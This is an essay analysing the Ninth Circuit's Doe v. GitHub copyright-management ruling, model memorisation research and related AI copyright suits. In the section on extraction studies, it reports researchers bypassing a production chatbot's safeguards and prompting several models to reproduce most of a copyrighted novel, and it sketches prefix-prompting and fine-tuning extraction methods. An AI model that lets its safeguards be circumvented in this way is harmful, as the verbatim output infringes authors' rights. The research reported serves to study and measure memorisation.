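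Programmers may be better placed than Beaulier. A 3D model's licence terms can sit in metadata or on a web page, and are easily lost when the format changes. Roe's header is text in the same file as her code, and converting text to tokens preserves it. If her header is missing from the training data, somebody probably ran a program that deletes text. A script that searches for copyright notices would be strong evidence of intent, even if its author only wanted to save computing power. A script that deletes all comments, or all repeated passages, looks more like Meta's file conversion.

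Beaulier's claim under paragraph (3) failed because he had not alleged distribution. Breyer read "distribute" as transferring a work to the public, such as by selling, renting or lending it, and Beaulier had alleged only use inside Meta. By the same reasoning, a company that keeps its stripped training files on its own servers would not be distributing them. Copilot is a joint product of GitHub and OpenAI, so a plaintiff might find that one company gave stripped files to the other. The defendants could answer that giving files to a business partner isn't transferring them to the public.

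Breyer gave Beaulier 21 days to amend his complaint, according to MLex's *Meta wins dismissal of AI training copyright suit, but amendment permitted* (2026). That period, counted from the day of the ruling, ended on September 16, the day the Ninth Circuit decided the Copilot case. Legal news coverage of the suit seems to stop there. An amended complaint would need facts suggesting that Meta set out to delete the credits, and such facts are hard to find without access to the company's code and internal messages. In New York, by contrast, Sookman reported that a claim that OpenAI intentionally removed CMI survived a motion to dismiss in December 2025.

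## Whether "new work" describes what a language model does

The Ninth Circuit held that Copilot creates "new works", even when a suggestion matches a programmer's file almost word for word. On the next page of the opinion, Judge Miller summarises the plaintiffs' examples as cases where Copilot "reproduced" essentially verbatim "copies" of their code. Both descriptions can be right, because a newly generated text can repeat existing wording.

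### Three meanings of "new"

Something can be new in different senses. A photocopy is a new page, even if every word on it is a century old. A translation of a novel is new writing because the translator chose the words, but all of it depends on the novel. If a programmer who has never seen Jane Roe's temperature function happens to write the same three lines, the result is new in a stronger sense, because none of it came from her code.

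| Text | A newly made copy? | A newly authored work? | Independent of Roe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A printout of Roe's file | Yes | No | No |
| A programmer's translation of her longer program into another language | Yes | Partly | No |
| A stranger's identical function, written without seeing hers | Yes | Yes, if it is creative enough | Yes |
| Copilot's word-for-word version of her memorised program | Yes | No | No |
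| A Copilot suggestion that draws on nothing of hers | Yes | Doubtful, with no human author | Yes |

Every row has a "yes" in the first column because of how US law defines a copy. Section 101 of the copyright title, which Lemley and Cooper discuss in detail, defines copies as "material objects" in which a work is "fixed", meaning stored stably enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it for more than a transitory period. When a user accepts Copilot's suggestion and saves the file, that file is a new copy, though the definition doesn't settle whose work it contains.

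But Section 101 also says that a work is fixed when someone stores it "by or under the authority of the author". Read literally, this definition would mean that an unauthorised copy is not a copy, so nobody could infringe by making one. Courts have ignored the problem, and Lemley and Cooper conclude that the plain text can't settle hard cases about AI.

The Ninth Circuit's holding depends only on Copilot's output being new in the sense that a photocopy is new. If a suggestion is a new copy that never had a notice on it, nobody has removed a notice from it, regardless of who wrote the words. "New copies" would have been more accurate than "new works".

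The panel's pleading test supports this narrow reading. Under that test, plaintiffs can't rely merely on the absence of CMI from "a similar or derivative work". Section 101 defines a derivative work as one "based upon one or more preexisting works", and the Ninth Circuit held in *Litchfield v. Spielberg* (1984) that a work is derivative only if it would infringe when made without permission. The panel's phrase therefore covers some infringing texts.

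So the Ninth Circuit did not hold that Copilot's output is original, or that a user can claim copyright in it. Roe could still register her longer program and sue for infringement over a matching suggestion. A court would then have to consider fair use, which the holding on output does not address.

Evidence on memorisation suggests that two common descriptions of language models are both too simple. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) notes that authors who sue tend to call models giant copying machines, while AI companies answer that models contain only "statistical correlations". The complaint against Copilot used what is usually the companies' description, saying that the model predicts the likeliest next piece of code from statistical patterns. This makes it easy to read too much into the decision,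 because such a model sounds as if it has learned to program and kept no particular code.

### How researchers test for memorisation

A model has memorised a passage if training has encoded that passage in the model's weights (its parameters). Researchers extract the passage when they get the model to produce it. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, insists on distinguishing memorisation from extraction, because a model may have memorised text that nobody has yet extracted.

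*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test. A researcher takes 100 tokens in a row from the training data, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50.

To reproduce a 50-token passage exactly, a model must choose the right token 50 times in a row. If it is 90% likely to choose the right token at each step, it will reproduce the passage about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed about 61% of the time. A long exact match therefore requires the right token to be close to certain at nearly every step, and the ordinary patterns of English or programming seldom make a token that predictable.

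Short matches are much weaker evidence of memorisation. Cooper gives fifty tokens, or about 37 words, as the accepted minimum. Roe's short function has only about fifteen tokens after its opening line, so a perfect match to them wouldn't show that a model had memorised her file. Any competent program, or anyone who knows the formula, might produce the same code independently.

The prompt can also invalidate a test for memorisation. If someone asks a chatbot to repeat the first sentence of a *Harry Potter* book and supplies the sentence, the chatbot will succeed without having memorised anything. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) notes that a model can repeat text from outside its training data just as successfully. Researchers therefore need to run the same procedure on similar text that can't have been in the training data, and count a passage as memorised only if its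 probability is clearly higher than that of the comparison text. Doe 5's examples have a milder version of this problem, since the prompt already contained a test from the same file.

Another approach measures how much difference a particular file made. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) describes research on "counterfactual" memorisation, which compares how well a model predicts an example when its training data includes that example and when it doesn't. This comes closest to testing whether Roe's file influenced a suggestion. An outsider can hardly do it for Copilot, because it would require retraining the model without her file.

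### Two hundred books and fourteen models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training. They picked 100 of the books at random and chose the rest deliberately, including bestsellers, obscure titles and books by the authors suing Meta in *Kadrey*.

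The researchers divided each book into overlapping 100-token passages, starting a new one every ten characters. *The Great Gatsby* produced about 27,000 passages. For each passage, they calculated the probability that the model would continue the first 50 tokens with exactly the next 50, and counted the passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%.

The controls suggest that a threshold of one in a thousand is cautious, even if it seems low. The researchers ran the same procedure on a novel published in 2025, after the developers had finished collecting the training data. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage reached even one in a quadrillion.

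The table gives results for J.K. Rowling's first *Harry Potter* novel and *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, the first named plaintiff in the case against Meta. Each percentage is the share of the book in passages the model would reproduce with at least the stated probability.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
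| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but it had memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*. A defendant could call memorisation a rare fault by quoting only the average.

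The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter* and let it continue. It produced almost the entire book, and Lemley and Cooper report a 99.2% match to the original. Most of the differences were in formatting or came from American spellings, because the researchers compared the output with a British edition. It would be strange to call that text new, except in the sense that a photocopy is new.

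Companies add extra safeguards against this to the models they sell to the public, but the safeguards don't always work. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract books from four such models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They recovered 76.8% of *Harry Potter* from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 just by asking the models to continue the text. After bypassing the safeguards, they recovered 95.8% from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They recovered only 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter.

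Those are the striking cases, but the team tried eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10% or less. The companies have since replaced these models, so the percentages are evidence that this can happen, but not of how often it happens with current products.

The experiments also measure what a determined person can extract from a model. Lemley and Cooper call it "regurgitation" when training text appears without anyone trying to extract it, and say that its frequency is poorly understood. The difference between extraction and regurgitation is smaller for Copilot than for a chatbot, because a programmer who types the start of a well-known function and waits for the rest is doing roughly what the researchers do.

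*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 study, made a larger claim, reporting that fine-tuning, or further training, let models reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book. Cooper considers that measurement invalid. The researchers gave each model detailed summaries of a book's passages, asked for a hundred versions of each passage, and counted any run of five words that appeared anywhere in the book, so a phrase like "two cups on the table" would count. Cooper accepts that the study's longest matches, some of them hundreds of words long, are genuine, but wrote the critique because people planning lawsuits wanted to cite the 85–90% figure. Cooper is not neutral, having co-written both book studies, but a five-word match is too short to show much.

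### Code, and GitHub's 1%

The book experiments don't show how much of Roe's code is in Copilot. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* describes two main ways that other researchers have tested models trained on code. Some give the model an empty prompt and search the training data for its output. Others give it the beginning of a training file and compare its continuation with the real one. A third group looks for secrets that programmers accidentally left in their files, such as access keys for online services.

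Matches in code are harder to interpret than matches in fiction because so much code is predictable. Thousands of people have written the same routine for opening a file, while nobody would independently write a page of *Harry Potter*. A test that counted every 50-token match would include a lot of code with no particular author, which makes the comparison with unseen code more important.

The best-known figure for Copilot is still GitHub's early one, that about 1% of suggestions may match training code. The threshold for a match was roughly 150 characters, or about 25 words of English prose. That is less than the usual minimum for claiming memorisation, though the comparison is rough because code breaks into shorter tokens.

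The 1% also measures something different from the 0.6% average for Llama 3.1 70B. GitHub counted suggestions, whereas Cooper, Lemley and colleagues counted passages of training data. GitHub's figure could be high if Copilot had memorised a single licence text and suggested it often, or low if it had memorised a million files that nobody ever prompted it to continue. Memorisation also varies so much between models, even between versions of the same one, that a number from Copilot's first years is now mostly of historical interest.

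After the model generates a suggestion, GitHub's duplicate filter, which is separate software, checks it for a match of about 150 characters with public code. Depending on the settings, the filter then blocks the suggestion or adds a link to the matching code and its licence.

Roe's three-line function is about 50 characters long and would never trigger the filter. A longer program might not trigger it either if the model renamed a variable every few lines, because each matching stretch would be too short. This is a known weakness of exact matching. Lemley and Cooper report that many outputs that appear to be failed extractions of a passage are near-verbatim copies of it.

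The filter changes what users see but not the model's weights, so a memorised program is still stored in them even if the filter blocks it. The option to display a link is more useful to Roe because it can supply the credit missing from the model's output. But it does so by searching for her file afterwards, which works even if her name isn't stored in the weights.

### Do the weights contain a copy?

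This creates a difficulty for the court's phrase "never contained that information". Suppose Copilot has memorised one of Roe's longer programs so well that anyone can retrieve it by typing the opening line. The weights then hold her program in some form because the companies trained the model on a file with her header at the top. When Copilot emits the program without the header, it seems to be copying from a stored version and leaving something out.

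Judge Tigar came close to that view in 2023. According to Skadden's *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight* (2024), he found the programmers had properly alleged that the companies designed their programs to remove CMI from the output.

When Lemley and Cooper published their article in 2026, no US court had decided whether a model's weights can be a copy of the works it was trained on. Copyright law doesn't require a copy to look like the original. A compressed music file is a string of numbers and may have lost some of the sound, but it is still a copy of the song. It also doesn't matter that engineers can't identify which weights hold Roe's program, as long as a machine can read the program back.

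On the other hand, a program can produce a text without containing it. Microsoft Word can produce *Hamlet*, but only if the user types in the play. Lemley and Cooper also discuss *No Man's Sky*, a video game that generates planets as the player reaches them, using a fixed set of materials and some randomness. They think a court would probably say that a planet wasn't in the game until the player arrived.

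This is why their test depends on how easily someone can extract the work. Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of *Harry Potter*, because a short prompt reliably produces the book. If a book emerges only once in a thousand attempts, they would say that the model has the ingredients for a copy and makes one when prompted. If the model contained that book, it would also have to contain the other 999 texts it produced, which nobody had written before. Lemley has represented AI developers in several leading cases, including *Kadrey*, but was not working for any client when the article was published.

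A test based on ease of extraction is awkward because a model could start to count as a copy when a researcher finds a better way to prompt it, even though its weights haven't changed. Better search methods can sometimes recover a passage on the first try that random sampling finds only once in a thousand tries. But the test still fits the facts better than a blanket rule that models always contain their training data or never do.

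It also makes the length of the prompt important. In Doe 1's example, Doe 1 entered 22 lines of his or her own code and got 18 more. This is very different from typing out *Hamlet* in Word, because Doe 1 did not type the 18 new lines, but it is also far from getting a whole novel from a few words.

Even if a court accepts that the weights contain Roe's program, she has to identify a notice that somebody removed from that copy.

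The model may have memorised the program without the header. In that case, Copilot removed no notice when it reproduced the program. Any removal would have happened during training or earlier, and would fall under the input theory that the panel refused to hear.

The model may have memorised the copyright header along with the code. *Scrub It Out!* (2025), a study of how to erase memorised data from code models, uses a copyright line with a year, a name and an email address as its example of a string a model might store. If so, the header stays in the weights, and leaving it out of a suggestion does not remove it from the stored copy.

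Lemley and Cooper say that models often memorise copyright notices even when they memorise nothing else from a book, because publishers repeat the same wording. In the book experiments, Llama could produce the standard notice from a 2025 novel that wasn't in its training data. So if Copilot prints a convincing notice above Roe's program, that doesn't prove it had stored her notice. It may only have learned what such notices look like.

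The model may not even have memorised Roe's own file. Llama's American spellings suggest that it learned *Harry Potter* largely from a source other than the British text in Books3. Popular code can likewise be learned from other people's copies, since models memorise a passage more readily when it appears many times in the training data. If forty people copied Roe's program into their own projects and thirty of them left off her header, the model may have learned the program mostly from versions without it. Those thirty people may have violated Section 1202(b) or broken her licence, but that doesn't mean GitHub removed anything.

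The objection therefore counts against the word "new" more than against the result. When a model reproduces a memorised program, the output isn't newly authored and certainly isn't independent of the programmer, but neither fact establishes the missing act of removal.

### What courts in Munich and London decided

In November 2025 two European courts considered whether a model contains copies of its training data, and gave opposite answers.

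In the Munich case, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the German society that manages rights for songwriters and music publishers sued over song lyrics. On November 11 the Munich Regional Court found that ChatGPT had memorised copyrighted lyrics and could reproduce them in response to simple prompts. It held that the lyrics in the outputs infringed copyright and that the lyrics memorised in the model were also copies under EU law. The decision was under appeal when Lemley and Cooper wrote.

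In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images, was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. According to the judgment, the model's weights "do not directly store the pixel values associated with billions of training images", and any single image has only a limited effect on them.

These decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the courts applied different laws to different models and had different evidence. In the Munich case, ChatGPT produced the lyrics when prompted, which is good evidence that the model contained them. The London court's remarks about billions of images describe the typical training image, which leaves little trace in the model. But researchers have extracted individual training images from Stable Diffusion, so the decision can't safely be read to mean that an image model never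 stores one. Under Lemley and Cooper's approach, ChatGPT could contain a copy of a particular song while Stable Diffusion contains no copy of a particular photograph.

US judges have so far dealt with a cruder argument, that a model is a derivative work of everything used to train it. A federal court in California rejected that argument in a case against Stability AI in 2023, and Judge Chhabria called a version of it "nonsensical" in *Kadrey*. Neither judge had to decide what follows if a plaintiff shows that a model has memorised a particular work. The US Copyright Office has said that weights can contain fixed copies, but Lemley and Cooper point out that the Office cited no case for this.

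The Munich and London courts considered copying, while the Ninth Circuit considered whether the programmers had alleged that someone removed a notice. An American court could therefore agree with the Munich court that the weights contain Roe's program and still follow the Copilot ruling. Roe would then have a possible infringement claim over the model itself, even if it never output her program, and could ask the court to order the model destroyed. The companies could reply that the stored copy is fair use, or that it is too trivial to count because users have no practical way to retrieve it. The London ruling wouldn't protect a company whose model printed her program in full, because a model can produce a copy without being one itself.

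## What the ruling changes for other cases and for programmers

Because the Ninth Circuit published its opinion in *Doe v. GitHub*, the opinion binds federal trial courts in nine western states, including California and Washington. Later Ninth Circuit panels must also follow it unless a larger panel, the Supreme Court or Congress changes the rule. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based in California and Microsoft is based in Washington, so the opinion will apply to many lawsuits against AI developers.

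Judges outside the Ninth Circuit can adopt or reject its reasoning. This matters most in New York, where Judge Stein is handling a large group of copyright suits against OpenAI, including some that authors first filed in California. A judge handling transferred cases normally applies his own circuit's federal law, so the Copilot ruling doesn't bind him even in the cases from California.

The programmers ordinarily had 14 days, until September 30, 2026, to ask the Ninth Circuit for a rehearing. Legal news outlets don't appear to have reported a petition. The deadline for asking the Supreme Court to hear the case is December 15, or later if the programmers sought a rehearing or get an extension. The justices would have reason to wait, because the contract claims are unfinished and the programmers could raise the DMCA question again after a final judgment. The Supreme Court also tends to take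 questions on which appeals courts disagree, and the Second Circuit's December decision in Raw Story's case was about standing, not what counts as removal.

### Song lyrics in Concord v. Anthropic

The day after the ruling came out, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told Judge Eumi Lee of the federal district court in Northern California that the decision supported its motion against a group of music publishers. It offered to file a short supplemental brief. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026), an entry on a litigation tracker aimed at authors and law firms, describes the filing.

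The music publishers Universal Music Group, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in 2023 over the lyrics of hundreds of songs. They alleged that Anthropic had infringed their copyrights and removed CMI such as copyright notices. Lee dismissed the CMI claim in March 2025 but let a revised version proceed that October, after the publishers alleged in more detail that Anthropic extracted text from web pages with software that strips copyright notices.

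The Copilot ruling helps Anthropic with only part of that dispute. If the music publishers argue that Claude removes a songwriter's name whenever it prints a lyric without the name, Lee will probably have to reject the argument. Like Copilot, Claude predicts one token at a time, so a memorised chorus in its output never included a credit that could be removed. At summary judgment, however, the parties have to offer evidence of how Claude works, whereas the Ninth Circuit only had to accept the programmers' own description of Copilot.

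A claim that software deleted notices from downloaded web pages is an input claim. The Ninth Circuit declined to hear an input claim, so Anthropic needs another defence against this one. It might argue that the deletion was an unintended side effect, which worked for Meta in *Beaulier*, or that the deletion could only have furthered a fair use, which worked for Meta in *Kadrey*.

Lyrics also differ from code in that nobody independently writes all the words of a Beach Boys song, while many programmers could write Jane Roe's three-line function without copying it. The music publishers could therefore sue for infringement directly. In March 2026 they asked Lee to rule that Anthropic had infringed 499 works by copying them in training and in Claude's output. Unlike the Copilot programmers, they don't need a CMI claim to challenge what the model produces.

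Anthropic responded in April with its own motion, arguing that training was fair use and that users, not Anthropic, cause any output that contains lyrics (PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026)).

A missing credit may also matter less when someone asks Claude for the lyrics of a particular song. They already know which song it is, so leaving out the title hides little. But someone who asks for a new song about heartbreak and receives a verse from an old one may not know its source, just as a stranger who receives Roe's function from Copilot may not know who wrote it. Under Section 1202(b), what the user already knows affects whether the missing information would help or hide an infringement.

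Lee heard the motions on October 21 but did not rule, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). The music publishers' lawyer said that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics in six months and could crowd the market. Lee asked how Claude's ability to write lyrics supported the claim that demand for the publishers' own songs was threatened. She also suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use and wondered how to "slice and dice" the case, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*.

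At a second hearing on October 30, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output at issue (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). She seems not to have ruled by early December. In what appears to be a separate, later suit, a California judge on November 4 dismissed music publishers' claims over more than 20,000 songs, with permission to amend (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

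Whether an output is an exact lyric or a mash-up matters much more for fair use than for CMI. An exact lyric competes more directly with the original, but the Copilot ruling on CMI covers both. Lee's decision on fair use could therefore affect the music publishers' CMI claim more than the Copilot ruling does. If she finds that training was fair use and agrees with Judge Chhabria's reasoning in *Kadrey*, the input claim will probably fail too.

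Anthropic is also using the ruling against BMG, another music publisher, before the same judge. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026), Anthropic asked Lee in October to dismiss BMG's CMI claim in full, arguing that Claude's outputs are new works and that BMG had not plausibly alleged any removal during training. Anthropic does not seek to dismiss BMG's infringement claim over copying for training in this motion.

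BMG alleges that Anthropic removed CMI from "torrented works" (files downloaded over a file-sharing network) and that it used datasets compiled by others. The datasets could weaken BMG's removal claim, because if someone else had stripped the notices before Anthropic received the files, Anthropic removed nothing from them. BMG would then have to rely on paragraph (3) and show that Anthropic distributed the works knowing about the earlier removal. Lee will hear the motion on February 24, 2027.

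Plaintiffs are still filing such claims. In October 2026, a music holdings company accused Anthropic of pirating songs and removing their CMI to train Claude, according to Law360's *Music Co. Accuses Anthropic Of Training Claude On Catalog*.

### Why CMI claims survived in New York

Nine months before the Copilot ruling, Stein (2025) let two CMI claims by Ziff Davis go ahead in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*. Ziff Davis owns more than 45 online publications and brands, including CNET, Mashable and IGN.

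Most of the difference from the Copilot case comes from the plaintiffs' legal theory. Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI had copied its articles into training datasets without their CMI, which is an input claim under paragraph (1). According to Loeb & Loeb, Stein found it plausible that OpenAI had removed the CMI and knew, or should have known, that this would make it easier for its users to infringe. The Intercept's surviving claim against OpenAI is also under paragraph (1); Judge Rakoff dismissed its paragraph (3) claim, according to his opinion on FindLaw.

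Ziff Davis also had better facts. OpenAI had published a sample of WebText, one of its training datasets, on GitHub under a licence that let anyone copy, modify, distribute or sell it, in wording that matches the MIT License. Ziff Davis alleged that the sample contained hundreds of full copies of the body text of its works, so it could point to actual files instead of inferring from ChatGPT's answers that copyright information had been removed. If it could also show that OpenAI's software had separated the text from the authors' names, the claim would probably pass the Ninth Circuit's test.

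The two courts come closest to disagreeing on the question of output. Ziff Davis had prompted ChatGPT to produce copies of its articles without CMI, and Stein thought it plausible that other users had received such copies. OpenAI argued that showing text on a screen is only a display. Stein rejected that argument at this stage because, according to the complaint, OpenAI's terms of use purport to transfer ownership of the output to the user.

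But paragraph (3) also requires an earlier removal. For the outputs, the complaint alleged that OpenAI had created versions of the articles "from which CMI was intentionally removed". In California, the plaintiffs would have to support that allegation with facts, and a generated article that merely lacks a byline would not be enough. Stein describes OpenAI's objections to this claim as concerning distribution and incomplete copies. He therefore seems not to have considered whether a generated article ever had CMI to remove, so his decision is weak evidence for a different reading of the statute.

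But in the same order, Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had broken another part of the DMCA by ignoring robots.txt files, which site owners use to ask automated programs not to collect their pages. He compared such a file to a "keep off the grass" sign.

| Case | Where the plaintiffs say CMI was removed | State of the CMI claim | Does the Copilot ruling bind the judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
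| *Concord v. Anthropic* | Preparation of training text | Awaiting a summary judgment ruling | Yes, but it did not decide an input theory |
| *BMG v. Anthropic* | Training material, with a dispute over outputs too | Motion to dismiss pending | Yes, on outputs |
| *The Intercept v. OpenAI* | Training material | Paragraph (1) claim survived dismissal | No |
| *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI* | Training material and outputs | Claims under paragraphs (1) and (3) survived dismissal | No |

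On September 4, 2026, twelve days before the Copilot ruling, OpenAI asked for summary judgment against Ziff Davis, The Intercept, the *New York Times* and other news publishers. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that the CMI claims fail as a matter of law, citing both *Kadrey* and *Beaulier*. Judge Stein can now consider the Ninth Circuit's reasoning too, but he doesn't have to accept it.

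### What a plaintiff has to plead, and where the facts are

Suppose Roe sues a developer in San Francisco and alleges that it stripped her header before training a model. A complaint with a good chance of surviving would contain facts about five things:

1. Her file had the header when the developer copied it. Git, the system that programmers use to track versions of their code, can show this, because it records what each version contained.
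2. The developer's later copy lacks the header.
3. A particular program or person deleted it.
4. The deletion was deliberate, unlike the side effect in *Beaulier*.
5. The developer knew, or had reason to know, that the deletion would help or hide an infringement, such as a user selling her code in a closed product.

Roe can prove what her own file contained, but the developer usually has the evidence about the deletion. Courts let plaintiffs plead some facts "on information and belief" when only the defendant knows them, but a plaintiff still needs a reason to think they are true. Roe might find one in a published sample of the training data, as Ziff Davis did. She might also find one in a technical paper on how the developer cleaned its data, or in documents made public in another lawsuit.

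If the complaint survives, Roe can fill the gaps through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and data. She should ask for the cleaning scripts, copies of the same file before and after cleaning, and messages in which engineers discussed why they removed notices. She should also ask whether a filter deletes notices from finished suggestions, since the Ninth Circuit did not consider a product that works that way.

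The New York cases show how much plaintiffs can learn about outputs. OpenAI produced a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions of the news publishers' works, or about one in 830,000 conversations. OpenAI says the publishers' experts found similar or lower rates. The longest verbatim matches OpenAI reports were 29 and 43 words.

Those figures come from a defendant's brief. Even at one in 830,000, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 copies. The rate also isn't directly comparable to GitHub's 1% for Copilot, because GitHub counted matches with any public code, while OpenAI's expert looked only for the plaintiffs' articles.

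The publishers' experts also tried to force the models to reproduce articles, using more than 250 million prompts and models and settings unavailable to ordinary ChatGPT users. OpenAI says the experts got partial reproductions of less than 2.6% of the works tested, averaging under 4.4% of the text of each. Such experiments help to prove memorisation and infringement, but for a CMI claim in California, a single script that deletes copyright lines may be stronger evidence.

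Programmers who want to bring an input claim over Copilot's original training may also be too late. Section 507 of Title 17 requires plaintiffs to sue within three years of when a claim arises, and courts in the Ninth Circuit generally count from when the owner discovered the violation or should have. The defendants would cite the publicity around the lawsuit in November 2022 to argue that owners should have known by then. Training a newer model on files whose copyright information was newly removed could create a new claim.

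### What open-source programmers have left

The appeal didn't involve the two contract claims in *Doe v. GitHub*, so they remain, and the case can now resume before Judge Tigar. The claim over the licences can succeed even if nobody removed a notice, but only if the licences bound GitHub and OpenAI when Copilot supplied the code.

The companies may deny that they did. GitHub can rely on its terms of service, though the programmers dispute their scope. OpenAI's position differs because users upload code under an agreement with GitHub.

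The contract claims may also be hard to run as a class action. The judge would have to decide whether the claims of perhaps millions of programmers have enough important questions in common. They share some, such as what the MIT License requires, but whether Copilot has reproduced a particular person's code would have to be decided separately for each programmer.

The difficulty of proving a financial loss could strengthen a request for a court order requiring Copilot to include credit with matching code. Courts are more willing to grant such orders when money would not adequately compensate for the harm.

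Programmers can also sue for copyright infringement. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the developer of open-source software for model railways sued a company that had copied files without the authors' names and copyright notices. The Federal Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that terms requiring such attribution can be conditions of the licence. Someone who ignores those conditions may have no permission to copy, and is then liable for infringement as well as breach of contract.

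That reasoning works better for outputs than for training. Skadden (2023) noted that open-source licences generally don't restrict how people use the code, which made it hard for the Copilot programmers to call training an infringing use. Owners of proprietary code may have a better argument. Roe's best case would involve a long, distinctive program that Copilot reproduces without her copyright notice. She would still have to overcome a fair use defence, and GitHub could use Anthropic's argument that users cause the outputs.

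The registration requirement could also delay her, because the Supreme Court held in 2019 that applying for registration isn't enough to sue. If she registers only after the infringement begins, she usually can't recover statutory damages or legal fees. Registration is also harder for a busy open-source project, because its code changes constantly and may belong to hundreds of contributors.

| Claim | What Roe mainly has to prove | Registration before suing? | Money without proof of loss |
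|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1202(b), notice deleted before training | Deliberate removal from an existing copy | No | $2,500 to $25,000 per violation |
| Breach of the open-source licence | The licence bound the company, and the company broke it | No | No statutory minimum |
| Copyright infringement | Copying of protected expression, without a fair use defence succeeding | Yes, for US works | Ordinarily $750 to $30,000 per work, if she registered in time |

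None of this requires a coding assistant to print Roe's name today, and the Ninth Circuit has removed one legal reason for GitHub to show the source links that its duplicate filter can supply. The risk partly moves to Copilot's users. A court order posted on GitHub Copilot Litigation, the website of the programmers' lawyers, describes the usual practice, in which programmers find existing code and incorporate it under the terms of its licence. A Copilot user may receive the code without learning that it has licence terms, and can still infringe Roe's copyright by publishing it, because infringement doesn't require intent.

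The ruling may encourage AI developers to leave copyright headers in their training data. Developers who delete them risk a claim for doing so, but a model that doesn't repeat them in its output is safe under Section 1202(b). Models trained on intact files might print more copyright notices, though some of those notices could be wrong, as Copilot's early output showed.

### A narrow rule, or lost attribution?

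Mullin called the decision a big win for internet users and programmers, and saw the lawsuit as an attempt to stretch a narrow provision into a new source of copyright liability. CCIA similarly described Section 1202(b) as a targeted anti-piracy provision, and warned that the plaintiffs' reading would have threatened people who create or transform digital content, as well as AI companies.

That concern is reasonable, because a rule that treated every missing credit as a removal would also apply to human writers and could expose a blogger who quotes a paragraph to a minimum of $2,500 in damages. Programmers who use Copilot at work now have less to fear, but those who published code in return for credit have lost the claim that offered the largest damages.

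The Authors Guild and the publishers' groups that backed the programmers do not seem to have responded publicly. But people who depend on attribution have good reason to worry. In 1998, unlabelled copies of a work usually existed because somebody had removed the label or copied the work without it, one copy at a time. A model can now supply the same unlabelled passage to thousands of people. The programmers estimated that Copilot produces roughly a billion matches a year. Even if most of those were boilerplate, the number remaining could be large.

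The court limited Section 1202's coverage of outputs more than some critics of the statute had wanted. Bersh's proposed exact-match rule would still have covered cases where leaving out the CMI is "technically avoidable". Bersh compares this with the allowance Congress made for broadcasters when compliance is technically infeasible or would cause financial hardship. Congress could write a similar rule for AI that requires credit when a filter can identify the source and excuses developers when it can't.
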